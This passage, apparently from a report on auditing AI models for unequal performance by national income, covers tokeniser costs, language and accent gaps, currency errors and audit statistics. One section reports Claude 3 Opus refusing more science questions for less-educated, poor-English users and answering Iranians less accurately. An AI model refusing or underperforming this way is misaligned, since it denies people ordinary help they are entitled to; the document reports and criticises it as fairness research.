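Averaging gaps across tasks can also hide which group a model favors. Suppose a model approves loans for applicants from rich countries 10 percentage points more often, and scholarships for applicants from poor countries 10 percentage points more often. If the auditor counts one gap as positive and the other as negative, the average is zero and the model looks fair. Averaging the sizes without the signs gives 10 points, which shows that the model treats the groups differently but not which group is worse off in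 each task. The auditor should report the gap for each task separately, including its direction.

A wrongly refused loan or visa usually harms people in poor countries more, because they already have fewer alternatives. This is a good reason to fix the gaps against them first, but not to record the opposite gap as zero, especially since the person it disadvantages may not be rich. As the household photographs showed, national income is a poor guide to how any particular family lives.

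Sometimes national income is a legitimate reason for treating people differently. If a professor can send a paywalled article to only one of two students, it makes sense to choose the one whose university is less likely to have a subscription. The same reasoning can count against people in poorer countries, for example when lower local wages justify a smaller payment for a delay. Auditors who accept income as a reason in the first case can't dismiss it in the second because they dislike the result. They should decide before the test whether income is relevant to the task. If it isn't, they should treat an unexplained gap in either direction as a failure.

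Someone also has to decide what the right weights are. Mazeika and colleagues proposed training models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and tested the idea on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its agreement with the majority votes of an AI-simulated assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. But the simulated members were Americans, with profiles drawn from United States census data, so the assembly was poorly suited to decide how much a Nigerian life is worth relative to an American one. For lives, an exchange rate of 1 between nationalities is a more defensible target, and developers can test for it without a simulated assembly.

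## Language, accent and price for users in poorer countries

An AI system can describe Niger accurately and fairly but still serve people there badly. They may write in a language the model handles poorly, speak with an accent it transcribes inaccurately, or find the service too expensive.

### How a tokeniser cuts up a sentence

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers usually build tokenisers with a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample of writing. It merges that pair into a new token, then searches again. In English text, "t" and "h" merge early, and "th" soon merges with "e", so "the" becomes a single token. The merging stops when the list of tokens reaches a chosen length, about 100,000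 for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o.

A language that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay in small pieces. Some scripts make this worse. An unaccented Latin letter takes up one byte, but a Telugu letter takes up three, so a Telugu word without any merges needs three tokens per character. Solatorio, Stefanini Vicente and colleagues (2024), in *Double Jeopardy and Climate Impact in the Use of Large Language Models*, show a Telugu text that takes 360 tokens, while its English equivalent takes 49 despite having more characters. They call the ratio between the two the premium:

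premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English, for the same sentence

Here the premium is 360 ÷ 49, or about 7.3. It raises the price because companies that sell developers access to models charge per token. It also slows answers, since a model writes one token at a time and three times as many tokens take about three times as long. Models can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a long report may fit in English but not in Telugu.

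### What the extra tokens cost

Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, and the provider charges $10 per million tokens for both. Two shops, one in a rich country and one in a poor country, each use the model to write 100,000 such sentences a year. All the figures are invented:

| | Rich country, English | Poor country, other language |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sentence | 20 | 60 |
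| Cost per year | $20 | $60 |
| Average income per person | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost as a share of average income | 0.033% | 6% |

The shop in the poor country pays three times as much in dollars and 180 times as much relative to average income. The difference in tokens accounts for a factor of 3 and the difference in income for a factor of 60. A perfect tokeniser would cut that shop's bill from 6% of average income to 2%, which is still 60 times the share paid by the shop in the rich country.

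Cheaper models help by shrinking the difference between the shops' bills. If the price per token fell by 90%, the shops would pay $2 and $6. The ratio would still be three, but the difference would fall from $40 to $4, which would probably matter more to the poorer shop. Exchange rates can undo some of this benefit. Solatorio and colleagues point out that providers typically charge in major currencies such as the dollar, so if a company's local currency loses half its value, its bill in that currency doubles.

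People who use a free chatbot or pay a monthly fee don't pay per token. The businesses, schools and developers that build services on a model pay the premium, though they may pass it on to their users.

### The gap in token counts has narrowed

In the best-known estimate of token costs, Solatorio and colleagues at the World Bank calculate that about 1.5 billion people, speaking languages mainly from lower-middle-income countries, could pay four to six times as much as English speakers. They counted the tokens in short Wikipedia excerpts that translators had put into about 200 languages, then combined each language's token count relative to English with estimates of how many people speak it in each country.

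The figure overstates the number of people, because someone who speaks two languages can count twice. The 1.5 billion make up 36% of the speakers in lower-middle-income countries, which implies a total of about 4.2 billion speakers, well above those countries' population. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

More importantly, the figure applies to GPT-4's tokeniser. The same paper also tested GPT-4o's, for which the share of these speakers with a premium of four to six fell from 36% to 1%. Adding up the paper's categories gives the share of speakers whose language takes less than about twice as many tokens as English, including English itself:

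| Countries | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 31% | 83% |
| Lower-middle-income | 25% | 90% |
| Upper-middle-income | 36% | 98% |
| High-income | 76% | 99% |

The gap between high- and low-income countries shrank from 45 points to 16. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's newer tokeniser for GPT-5, so the improvement carried over. But about one in ten speakers in low-income countries still had a premium of four to six.

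With the older tokeniser, lower-middle-income countries had higher premiums than low-income ones. Script is a likely reason, since people in India and Bangladesh mostly write in non-Latin scripts, while many African languages use Latin letters. An auditor who looked only at income would wrongly expect the poorest countries to have the highest premiums.

### Quality by language

A high premium would matter less if the model worked equally well in every language. Solatorio and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o translate sentences into English, then judge whether each translation had exactly the same meaning as the original English version:

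| Language | Premium, GPT-4 | Premium, GPT-4o | GPT-4o translations judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.62 | 1.38 | 89.6% |
| Chinese | 2.02 | 1.34 | 79.4% |
| Hindi | 4.82 | 1.59 | 67.1% |
| Odia | 12.59 | 5.05 | 65.0% |
| Bengali | 5.88 | 1.71 | 63.8% |
| Dzongkha | 12.46 | 9.22 | 2.9% |
| Nuer | 4.03 | 3.27 | 0.8% |
| Santali | 12.96 | 13.93 | 0.1% |

The amount of text available for training seems to explain GPT-4o's translation accuracy better than national income or the number of tokens a language needs. Most speakers of Hindi, Odia and Santali live in India, so national income can't explain why GPT-4o translated the first two fairly well and Santali hardly at all. Odia needs three times as many tokens as Hindi for almost the same accuracy, while GPT-4o fails nearly every time with Nuer, a language of South Sudan that needs fewer tokens than Odia.

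The percentages are rough. GPT-4o graded its own translations, and its verdicts depended on the instructions. The score for Chinese dropped from 79.4% to 69.5% when GPT-4o had to give a verdict without first explaining it. The researchers also chose several of the languages because their premiums were high, so the table exaggerates how badly a typical language of a poor country does. But Nuer's score of 0.8% is so low that the translations would be unusable even after allowing for these problems.

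The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in that language. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages of low- and middle-income countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers, have few for their size. The World Bank concludes that models are often too inaccurate to be useful where information is hardest to get. That is plausible, but the post gives no test scores, so it can't show how large the gap in quality is or whether it is shrinking.

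The mix of languages on the web only partly explains the mix in training data, because developers also choose which text to keep. According to *Artificial Divides* (Peng, 2024), English made up about 45% of Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, but nearly 93% of the final training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020. Common Crawl supplied 60% of that data. Even if the other 40% had been entirely English, an unfiltered Common Crawl would have brought the English share to only about 67% (0.6 × 45% + 40%). Much of the remaining difference must have come from OpenAI's filtering for quality. Chinese fell from about 5% of Common Crawl to 0.1% of the training data, and Telugu ended up with 0.001%.

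Newer models give mixed evidence. Asking in Yorùbá clearly lowered accuracy in the Nigerian tests of 2026, while language made little difference in MultiGlobeQA. *PolySpeech-100*, a test of how well models understand speech in over 100 languages and dialects, shows larger differences. The scores below from *PolySpeech-100* (2026) are out of 100:

| Model | English | Afrikaans | Mesopotamian Arabic | Albanian | Amharic |
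|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 90.1 | 74.9 |
| gpt-audio-mini | 95.9 | 80.5 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 91.0 | 41.7 | 54.9 | 35.6 | 28.8 |

The gap between English and Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, is 72 points for OpenAI's small audio model but 23 for Gemini. Better models can therefore narrow the gap substantially, though Gemini still performs much worse for Amharic speakers than for English speakers. The test is probably too easy to separate Gemini's stronger languages, since it has identical scores of 98.0.

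The scores follow national income only loosely. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 33.7 on Estonian, although Estonia is a high-income country, and 54.9 on Mesopotamian Arabic, spoken mainly in Iraq. Estonian has about a million speakers, while the Arabic dialect has far more and many related dialects. Rich countries with small languages can share this problem with poor ones, but they can more easily pay to fix it, and more of their residents can switch to English.

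### Currencies and units of measurement

People in different countries also use different currencies and units. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for the economic output per person of 148 countries, each in 112 currencies. They took the percentage error of each answer, capped it at 100%, and subtracted the average from 100. An answer 25% too low therefore scores 75, and one double the true figure scores 0.

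When free to choose a currency, the models answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time. They were also most accurate in dollars, averaging a score of 63. The larger models averaged 43 when asked to answer in the currency of a high-income country. Bui and colleagues call this 34% better than the average for currencies of low-income countries, which would be about 32 if they mean a ratio, or 9 if they mean points.

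Exchange rates may explain part of this gap. Currencies of poor countries are more likely to lose value quickly, and a model that uses an old rate will get the conversion wrong. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing the most favourable monthly rate of the year. Scores also fell with the currencies and units of richer countries. They fell by 27 to 38 points when the researchers asked in Korean for an answer in won, compared with dollars, and by more than 70 points when they asked in Japanese for distances in *ken*, a traditional unit. Llama 3.3 scored 57 on food prices per kilogram in countries that use kilograms, but 29 when it had to give the same prices per pound, the unit used in the United States.

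Asking the models to reason step by step almost removed the currency gap in accuracy for the largest ones. They recalled the figure in dollars, looked for the exchange rate and multiplied. But the longer answers used more tokens, so a figure in Eritrean nakfa could cost up to four times as much as the same figure in dollars. Language can add to this cost. If a model reasoned in a language that costs three times as much as English, that nakfa figure could cost twelve times as much as the English answer in dollars.

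The seven models are now old, and many current models reason before answering by default. They probably make fewer conversion mistakes, but the extra step still uses tokens unless a program does the conversion.

### Accents

A voice assistant can turn speech into text and pass the text to a language model, or it can process the sound directly. In the first design, accent matters mostly when it causes transcription errors. In the second, the accent itself can also influence the model's response, as it might influence an interviewer.

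In a November 2026 University of Washington study, models scored American and British accents highest, Indian accents in the middle, and Chinese and Nigerian accents lowest. The two rich countries come first, but the rest of the order doesn't follow income. Indian accents scored higher than Chinese ones, although average income in China is about five times that in India, and higher than Nigerian ones, although India and Nigeria are in the same income group. Familiarity with English doesn't fully explain the order either, since English is an official language in both India and Nigeria. The models may have been trained on more recordings of Indian speakers.

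Other accent studies found gaps that range from negligible to moderate, depending mostly on the task. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested several models on spoken multiple-choice questions. Averaged over male and female voices, one of the Voxtral models, from the French company Mistral, got 80.0% right with American accents and 79.0% with Indian ones. With the answer options in reverse order, it got 76.8% right with American accents and 77.8% with Indian ones. Because the direction of the gap changed with the order of the options, these results are not good evidence of bias against speakers with either accent.

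Open-ended advice gives a model more room to treat people differently. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used another AI model to rate how helpful replies were to speakers with six accents. LFM2-Audio gave Southern British speakers the most helpful replies and Eastern European speakers the least helpful, a gap of 0.59 points. The gap was only 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best replies overall. Eastern Europe includes high-income countries such as Poland and Czechia, so this result doesn't follow national income either. The models were about equally polite to everyone (88% of respectfulness comparisons were ties), so a user who got worse advice would have had little reason to notice.

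The same study also had the AI judge pick the best and worst replies from small groups, and the accents hardly differed on this measure. A statistical model used these choices to estimate a "worth" for each accent. The chance that one accent's reply beats another's is its worth divided by the sum of the two. The worths ranged from 0.151 to 0.184, compared with 0.167 each if all six accents were equal. The accent with the highest worth would therefore beat the one with the lowest about 55% of the time (0.184 ÷ 0.335), and no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. Pooling the models could hide a larger gap in one of them, such as LFM2-Audio.

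*VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' answers to open-ended requests changed with the speaker's accent, with higher scores for larger differences. On recordings from 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 for giving advice and 1.97 for reviewing job candidates. The models most sensitive to accent on these recordings also tended to be the most sensitive on a separate set (rank correlation 0.76), so this sensitivity seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. The score measures only the size of the differences, so it can't show which speakers got worse advice.

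An accent is a weak proxy for the country a user lives in, because it mostly reflects where they grew up. A Nigerian engineer in London has the same accent as a cousin who stayed in Lagos. A voice assistant that does badly with Nigerian accents will work badly for both, regardless of the income of the country they live in.

### When the model is told who is asking

Language and accent only hint at a person's background. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara stated the background directly by putting a short biography of the user before each question. They varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions covered science and common misconceptions, and had known answers that did not depend on who was asking.

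The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all long out of date. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated user with poor English, compared with under 4% without a biography. It was also less accurate for users from Iran than for equally educated users from the United States.

Refusing a science question because of the user's schooling is hard to justify, since the correct answer is the same for everyone. The evidence on national income is much weaker. The country comparison covered only the United States, China and Iran, and Iran differs from the other two in more than wealth. A model that had learned to be cautious about sanctions or weapons might refuse more questions from Iranians even if Iran were rich.

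Later studies have used more realistic tasks. When prompts described the user, models gave simpler explanations to students from low-income families and put lower prices on an hour's wait in poorer countries. The study of waiting times is the better template for an audit of national income, because it changed only the country. Nobody seems to have repeated Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions for every country in that way. This would cost little, and the answers could be checked for accuracy, whereas an hour's wait has no correct price.

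Few people describe their background when they start talking to a chatbot, but the model may have this information more often than they realise. Many chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, and a company can add a customer's country to the prompt without the customer seeing it.

### Subscriptions and usage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at $20 a month. The annual price of $240 is at least 20% of average income in every low-income country and less than 1.7% in every high-income one, by the World Bank's current thresholds. Peng combined the price with the model's performance in local languages and found that sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa were at a large disadvantage compared with North America and Europe. The basic chatbot is free, and since 2025 OpenAI has also sold a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, introduced in India at 399 rupees (less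 than $5) a month.

According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), less than 1% of ChatGPT usage comes from low-income countries, which have about 9% of the world's people. Poor internet access accounts for much of the difference, since these countries have about 3% of the world's internet users. But even their internet users use ChatGPT less than a third as much as the average internet user.

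Price is only one possible reason for the remaining gap, since a cheaper subscription would do little for someone who has no smartphone or speaks only Nuer. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. Firms that don't use AI mainly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs. In public services, the main obstacles include limited support for local languages, limited skills and poor connectivity, especially in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

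## Whether national income should be a standard axis of audits

An AI developer could publish a model's results for each of the World Bank's four income groups, alongside the usual figures for sex and race. For a test of factual accuracy, the developer would report each group's error rate, the number of countries and questions behind it, and the year of the Bank's list. The proposal is only that developers and auditors should do this routinely. It would not make national income a protected attribute or give anyone a new right to sue. Similarly, New York's hiring law makes employers publish their impact ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

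The four rates would not have to be equal either. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) call for models to perform evenly across groups, but a developer who considers that unrealistic could still publish the rates. Even if Kerche and colleagues are right that bias is intrinsic to generative AI, its size can differ between models, and people choosing a model would benefit from knowing how large it is in each.

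### Country of birth and life chances

In *Aliens and Citizens*, Carens (1987) compared citizenship of a rich Western democracy to feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their chances in life. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Carens argued that they shouldn't know their country of birth either, because it is just as much a matter of luck, and people who knew whether their country was rich or poor would choose rules that favoured it.

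In *The Birthright Lottery*, Shachar (2009) likens citizenship of a rich country to inherited property, which the law passes on to a restricted group of heirs. She adds that almost every other field of public life has rejected such reliance on birth.

Carens argued for open borders, and Shachar argued that people who inherit a valuable citizenship should share some of its benefits. Neither argument was about AI, but both treated country of birth, like race and sex, as a trait people don't choose. That alone can't justify an audit, because people don't choose their height or month of birth either. An auditor also needs reason to think that the trait makes a large difference to people's lives.

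There is good evidence that country of birth does. Milanovic, in *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), used household surveys from 118 countries, most of them from around 2008. Milanovic ranked each country's people by income, divided them into 100 groups of equal size and took the average income of each group. A regression then estimated how well two facts about a country predict these averages:

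log of group's income = b₀ + b₁ × log of national output per person + b₂ × Gini coefficient + error

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a country's incomes are, from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one person has all of it. A country's average income and its Gini coefficient together accounted for 66% of the variation in income when countries were weighted equally, and 61% when they were weighted by population. About 97% of people live in the country where they were born, so country of birth determines both for nearly everyone.

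These percentages measure how well a person's country predicts their income, not how much it causes that income. A farmer who moved from Niger to Norway would not necessarily earn what Norwegians earn. The share has probably fallen since 2008, because China and India have grown much faster than most rich countries. But the gap between rich and poor countries was so large that even a century of much higher growth in poor countries would not close it, according to VoxEU's *income inequality and citizenship*.

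Audits by sex and race can miss gaps by national income entirely. In the Nigerian tests of 2026, even the strongest models did far worse on Nigeria than on the United Kingdom and the United States. A question about how many Nigerian households have clean water doesn't involve anyone's sex or race, so a developer could remove every gap between men and women, and between racial groups, without changing these scores.

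### Income as a proxy

National income may only be a proxy for something that affects models more directly, such as the amount of text about a country, the languages its people speak or, when a model judges people, their race. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong for well-documented countries and 30% for poorly documented ones, whatever their income. If 80% of rich countries and 20% of poor ones are well documented, the error rates will be 14% for rich countries (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%) and 26% for poor ones. An audit by income would show a gap of 12 percentage points even though income has no effect of its own.

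That gap still matters to anyone who asks about a poor country. The audit measured a real difference in service but not its cause, just as an audit by sex can find more errors for women without explaining them. Treating the income label as the explanation would be a mistake, because a developer who took the 12 points as evidence of prejudice against poor countries might try to change the model's attitudes when it needed more documents.

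An auditor can adjust for the amount of text about each country, but this may remove part of the effect of income. There is less text about poor countries partly because they are poor and have fewer universities, newspapers and internet connections. The unadjusted gap shows how much worse the model does on poor countries as they are, while the adjusted gap estimates how much worse it would do if they were as well documented as rich ones. Developers need the adjusted gap to choose a remedy, but it doesn't replace the unadjusted one.

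Race and region are harder to separate from income, since most low-income countries are in Africa. The most useful cases are countries whose income is unusual for their region. If a model treats Botswana much like Niger, and Yemen much like its rich neighbour Oman, region describes the gap better than income does.

National income is sometimes a poor proxy. Mihalcea and colleagues illustrate AI's failures with invented users, including a boy in Romania and French-speaking pupils in Canada. Both countries are high-income, so an audit by income group would average these users' problems with the results for Americans and Germans.

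### When countries should get different answers

A test that expects the same output for every country can reward a model for being wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They wrote eight sets of questions to test whether models recognise differences that are real or justified. One question asks whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010, or whether the two were within 5% of each other.

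In half of each set, the right answer is to name one of the groups. In the other half, it is to treat them alike. Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

difference awareness = A ÷ number of questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + X)

A is the number of questions on which the groups differ and the model names the correct group. X is the number on which the groups don't differ but the model names one.

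Imagine a version of the test that compares rich and poor countries, with 100 pairs that differ on some statistic and 100 that don't. Suppose the richer country is ahead in 70 of the pairs that differ. A model that always says the richer country is ahead scores 0.70 for difference awareness, but only 70 ÷ (70 + 100), or 0.41, for contextual awareness, because it also claims a difference in the 100 pairs that have none. A model that calls every pair equal scores 0 for difference awareness, although a test that penalised all differences would give it full marks.

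GPT-4o and a small Google model, Gemma-2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising differences. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was. Likewise, an instruction to treat all countries equally might lead a model to deny that life expectancy differs between Chad and Japan.

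Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024, but newer models still have the problem. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Zhang and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether the case called for different treatment before answering. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But giving a model the correct first decision did not always improve its final answer, so the method is only a partial remedy. The study also used only the questions about values, whose answer keys are open to dispute. One key, for example, favours special efforts to recruit Black Americans as university and college teachers.

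For questions of fact, auditors should compare how accurate a model is about each country, not how similar its answers are. In descriptions and advice, a difference between two countries is justified if it follows from a true and relevant fact about them, and if the model would draw the same conclusion from that fact about any other country.

An auditor can test the last condition by stating the fact in the prompt. For example, if a model describes the same debt as riskier for Somalia than for Belgium, the auditor can give both countries the same interest rate and currency, and most of the difference should disappear. Similarly, a model that advises a Ugandan to accept less than a German for an hour's delay should stop doing so when the prompt gives both the same wage.

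Decisions about individuals need a stricter rule, because a fact about a country may not hold for an individual applicant. Even if borrowers from one country repay less often on average, a bank's model should judge applicants on their own income and repayment record.

### Poor people in rich countries

National averages hide people who are poor in a rich country. Lein, Borah and colleagues report in *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions* that in 2022 only Costa Rica had a higher poverty rate than the United States among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An audit by national income would count an American student who shares an outdated school computer as a user in a high-income country.

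National averages describe individual incomes better in some countries than in others. In Milanovic's data for 2008, adjusted for local prices, the poorest 1% of Brazilians had less than $300 a year each, and the richest 1% had about $60,000. Germany's poorest 1% had about $2,200, which was more than roughly 60% of people in China had. Living in Germany was therefore a much better indicator of a person's income than living in Brazil.

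This objection is a strong reason to add household income to audits that compare users, and the results for household photographs support doing so. It is a weaker reason to leave out national income, because a chatbot could serve rich and poor Ugandans equally badly, and a comparison of households within Uganda would find no gap. The objection also matters little when the question is about a country, because a wrong figure for Chad's population is equally wrong whether the person asking is rich or poor.

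### Duties across borders

Some philosophers deny that inequality between countries is unjust. In *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish translation of a 2005 article, Nagel contrasts two views. Cosmopolitans think that people owe fairness to everyone in the world, and that separate states are an obstacle to it. Nagel defends the "political" view, on which people owe each other equality because they live under the same state, which makes them obey its laws and acts in their name. Norwegians and Nigeriens do not share a state, so on this view they do not owe each other equality.

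Nagel still accepts a duty to help people who face starvation or early death from preventable disease. That duty depends on how badly off they are, not on how they compare with others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013, revised June 2026) sets out several replies to Nagel. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that the World Trade Organization makes rules that poor countries cannot realistically refuse, and Arash Abizadeh argues that states coerce foreigners whenever they police a border. If coercion crosses borders, Nagel's own reasoning suggests that some duties of justice do too. These replies apply to AI only in some cases. A visa applicant can't opt out of a model the immigration office uses, but nobody has to subscribe to a chatbot. A Californian company selling subscriptions in Niamey looks more like a trading partner than a government,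 and the philosopher Brian Barry doubted that trade alone creates duties of fair play.

The case for reporting holds whichever side of this argument is right, because publishing an error rate doesn't redistribute anything. A hospital in Uganda that is choosing between two models needs to know how well each works there. Governments have a further reason to want local results. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that AI systems that shape a society's main institutions must meet egalitarian standards, with particular attention to the worst-off. If Kenya's government uses a foreign model in its public services, it owes Kenyans fair treatment even on Nagel's view, and it can't check whether they get it without results for Kenya.

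If Nagel is right that rich countries owe poor ones help but not equality, the error rate for low-income countries matters more than the gap between their rate and that of high-income countries.

### More groups and more false alarms

Each new axis divides the data further. New York's law already requires figures for 14 combinations of sex and race, and crossing these with four income groups would make 56. An employer with 2,800 applicants would then have an average of 50 per combination instead of 200.

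More comparisons also produce more false alarms. Four income groups form six pairs. If no real gaps existed and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The comparisons aren't independent because pairs share groups, so the true figure would be somewhat different, but still well above 5%.

Auditors can limit both problems by choosing one main comparison before they see the results, such as low-income against high-income countries. They can report the others as exploratory or apply a stricter significance threshold to them, such as 5% divided by six. They also don't have to cross income with every other trait. When questions are about countries, auditors can write as many as the test needs, but there are only 25 low-income countries to ask about.

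### Social determinants

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, arguing that audits should measure social determinants, their term for the conditions in which people live. They argue that fairness research neglects these conditions and concentrates on sensitive attributes, roughly what the law calls protected attributes.

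Tang and colleagues set three tests for whether a variable captures social context. It must describe a context, such as a neighbourhood or a jurisdiction, rather than a person. Social forces, such as public investment, must largely explain why it differs from place to place. If it is an average over people, the boundaries of the group must not depend on the trait being averaged. Race fails the first test. A postcode fails the second because it is only an administrative label, but school funding per pupil in a postcode area passes all three. Their examples come from the United States, but national income per person seems to pass as well. It describes a country, history and policy shape it, and national borders such as Chad's were not drawn by sorting people by income.

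People with the same protected attributes can differ widely. In California, African American women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This comparison is partly circular, because low incomes are one reason an area counts as deprived. A medical comparison avoids that problem. Among White women in one American healthcare system, the average age at first breast cancer screening differed by more than three years between richer and poorer areas, even though the same guideline applied everywhere.

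Tang and colleagues also use a mathematical model of college admissions to argue that correcting for one attribute can create a new disadvantage. In the model, a quota for an under-represented minority can make competition tougher for non-minority applicants from a poor region than for minority applicants from a rich one. The result relies on assuming that academic preparation doesn't depend on race within a region, which excludes the possibility of discrimination inside schools.

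Tang and colleagues argue that social determinants differ from sensitive attributes because determinants describe conditions someone could change, such as the quality of schools rather than the postcode they are in. By the same reasoning, national income is less useful to measure than the conditions that contribute more directly to a model's failures. An AI company can't make Niger rich, but it can pay for more training text in Hausa, one of the country's main languages.

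Social Determinant Parity, a proposed metric, compares a system's outcomes across levels of a social determinant, such as area deprivation. An audit by national income would apply the same idea to countries. Choosing the determinant is difficult, because an auditor who tried dozens would find some gaps by chance. National income has the practical advantage that the World Bank publishes it for nearly every country.

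### How to run the audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model answers public health questions less accurately for poor countries. The audit could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose whose country to test.** In this case it is the subject country. To test user countries instead, the auditor would ask one general question, such as how to treat a burn, and change the country in the user's profile.
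2. **Decide whether ground truth exists.** Vaccination rates have a right answer, although the official figures may be less reliable for some countries. If the test concerns tone or advice, the auditor should write down beforehand which facts would justify a difference.
3. **Change only the country.** The rest of the prompt should stay the same, including any worked example. The choice of example alone greatly changed the income gap in WorldBench. Repeating each prompt several times shows how much the answers vary by chance.
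4. **Equalise the mix of questions.** The simplest way is to ask the same questions about every country. If some countries lack data, the auditor can standardise the scores.
5. **Treat countries as the independent units.** The auditor averages the answers for each country first, then compares the country averages. Milanovic ran each analysis twice, once counting countries equally and once by population, and an audit should do the same.
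6. **Add controls for language and data volume.** The number of web pages in a country's main languages and the length of its Wikipedia article are rough but cheap measures. The report should give the gap with and without them.
7. **Report gaps in both directions.** The report should give each group's error rate and say which group did worse on each task, including tasks on which rich countries did worse.

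### Why 2,000 answers may count as 25

The fifth step matters most for statistical certainty. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions about each of 20 low-income and 20 high-income countries. The model gets 45% of the 2,000 answers about low-income countries right and 55% of the 2,000 about high-income ones. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be:

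√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 2,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The 10-point gap would be more than six times the standard error. Researchers usually call a gap significant once it reaches about twice the standard error, so this one would look certain.

But suppose the 100 questions were all rewordings of one question, such as how many people live in the country. A model that doesn't know the population of Chad will get nearly all 100 wrong, and a model that does know it will get nearly all of them right. The answers about each country then add little to one another. The formula for clustered scores, introduced for the chart experiment, gives the effective number of answers. If ρ, the share of the variation that comes from differences between countries, is 0.8, the 2,000 answers about each income group are worth:

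2,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.8) ≈ 25

The standard error depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Effective answers per income group | Standard error of the gap | 10-point gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1.6 points | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 336 | 3.8 points | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 11.2 points | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 14.1 points | 0.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 15.7 points | 0.6 |

With ρ at 0.8, chance could easily produce the whole gap. In the last row, the model gets either all or none of the questions about a country right, so 20 countries provide 20 observations. Rewording the questions in more ways would not help. The auditor should ask about different topics, which lowers ρ, and include more countries.

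Wang and colleagues turned 66 legal scenarios into sets of 1,000 questions by rewording each scenario about 15 times, then used a cluster bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in their scores. This method repeatedly draws whole scenarios at random, with all their rewordings, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores shows how uncertain the original score is. An auditor of national income would draw whole countries instead of scenarios.

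Milanovic made a similar allowance. One version of the analysis used average years of schooling instead of output per person and weighted countries by population. Although it had 9,083 observations, they came from only 91 countries, and the estimated effect of a country's inequality was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

An auditor who tests all 25 low-income countries can report that the model did worse on them, since there are no other low-income countries to generalise to. But the number of countries matters if the auditor concludes that income is the reason, because the 25 countries also share many other features.

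### Choosing between income, language and data coverage

Several fairly simple tests could show which axis best describes a gap:

| Test | Points towards income | Points towards language or data coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Chile and Bolivia | Scores fall with income | Scores are similar, or follow the amount of text |
| Compare a rich country with little text, such as Brunei, with a poorer one that has a lot, such as India | The richer country does better | The better-documented country does better |
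| Give the model a document that contains the answer | The gap remains | The gap disappears |
| Describe an unnamed country as "low-income" or "high-income" | The tone or advice changes | Nothing changes |
| Keep the user's country the same and change the language | Scores stay the same | Scores change |

None of these is decisive by itself. For example, a gap that remains after the model has the right document could come from the model's difficulty with unfamiliar place names.

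For speech and translation, the existing evidence favours auditing by language. An average for an income group would hide both GPT-4o's failure with Santali and one speech model's poor results in Estonian. Auditors of these systems should report results by language first and use income to show where the worst-served speakers live.

The evidence favours auditing by national income when models put a price on people's time. In the study of waiting times, average income explained most of the differences between countries for two of the five models. An audit by language would have missed these differences because every prompt was in the same language.

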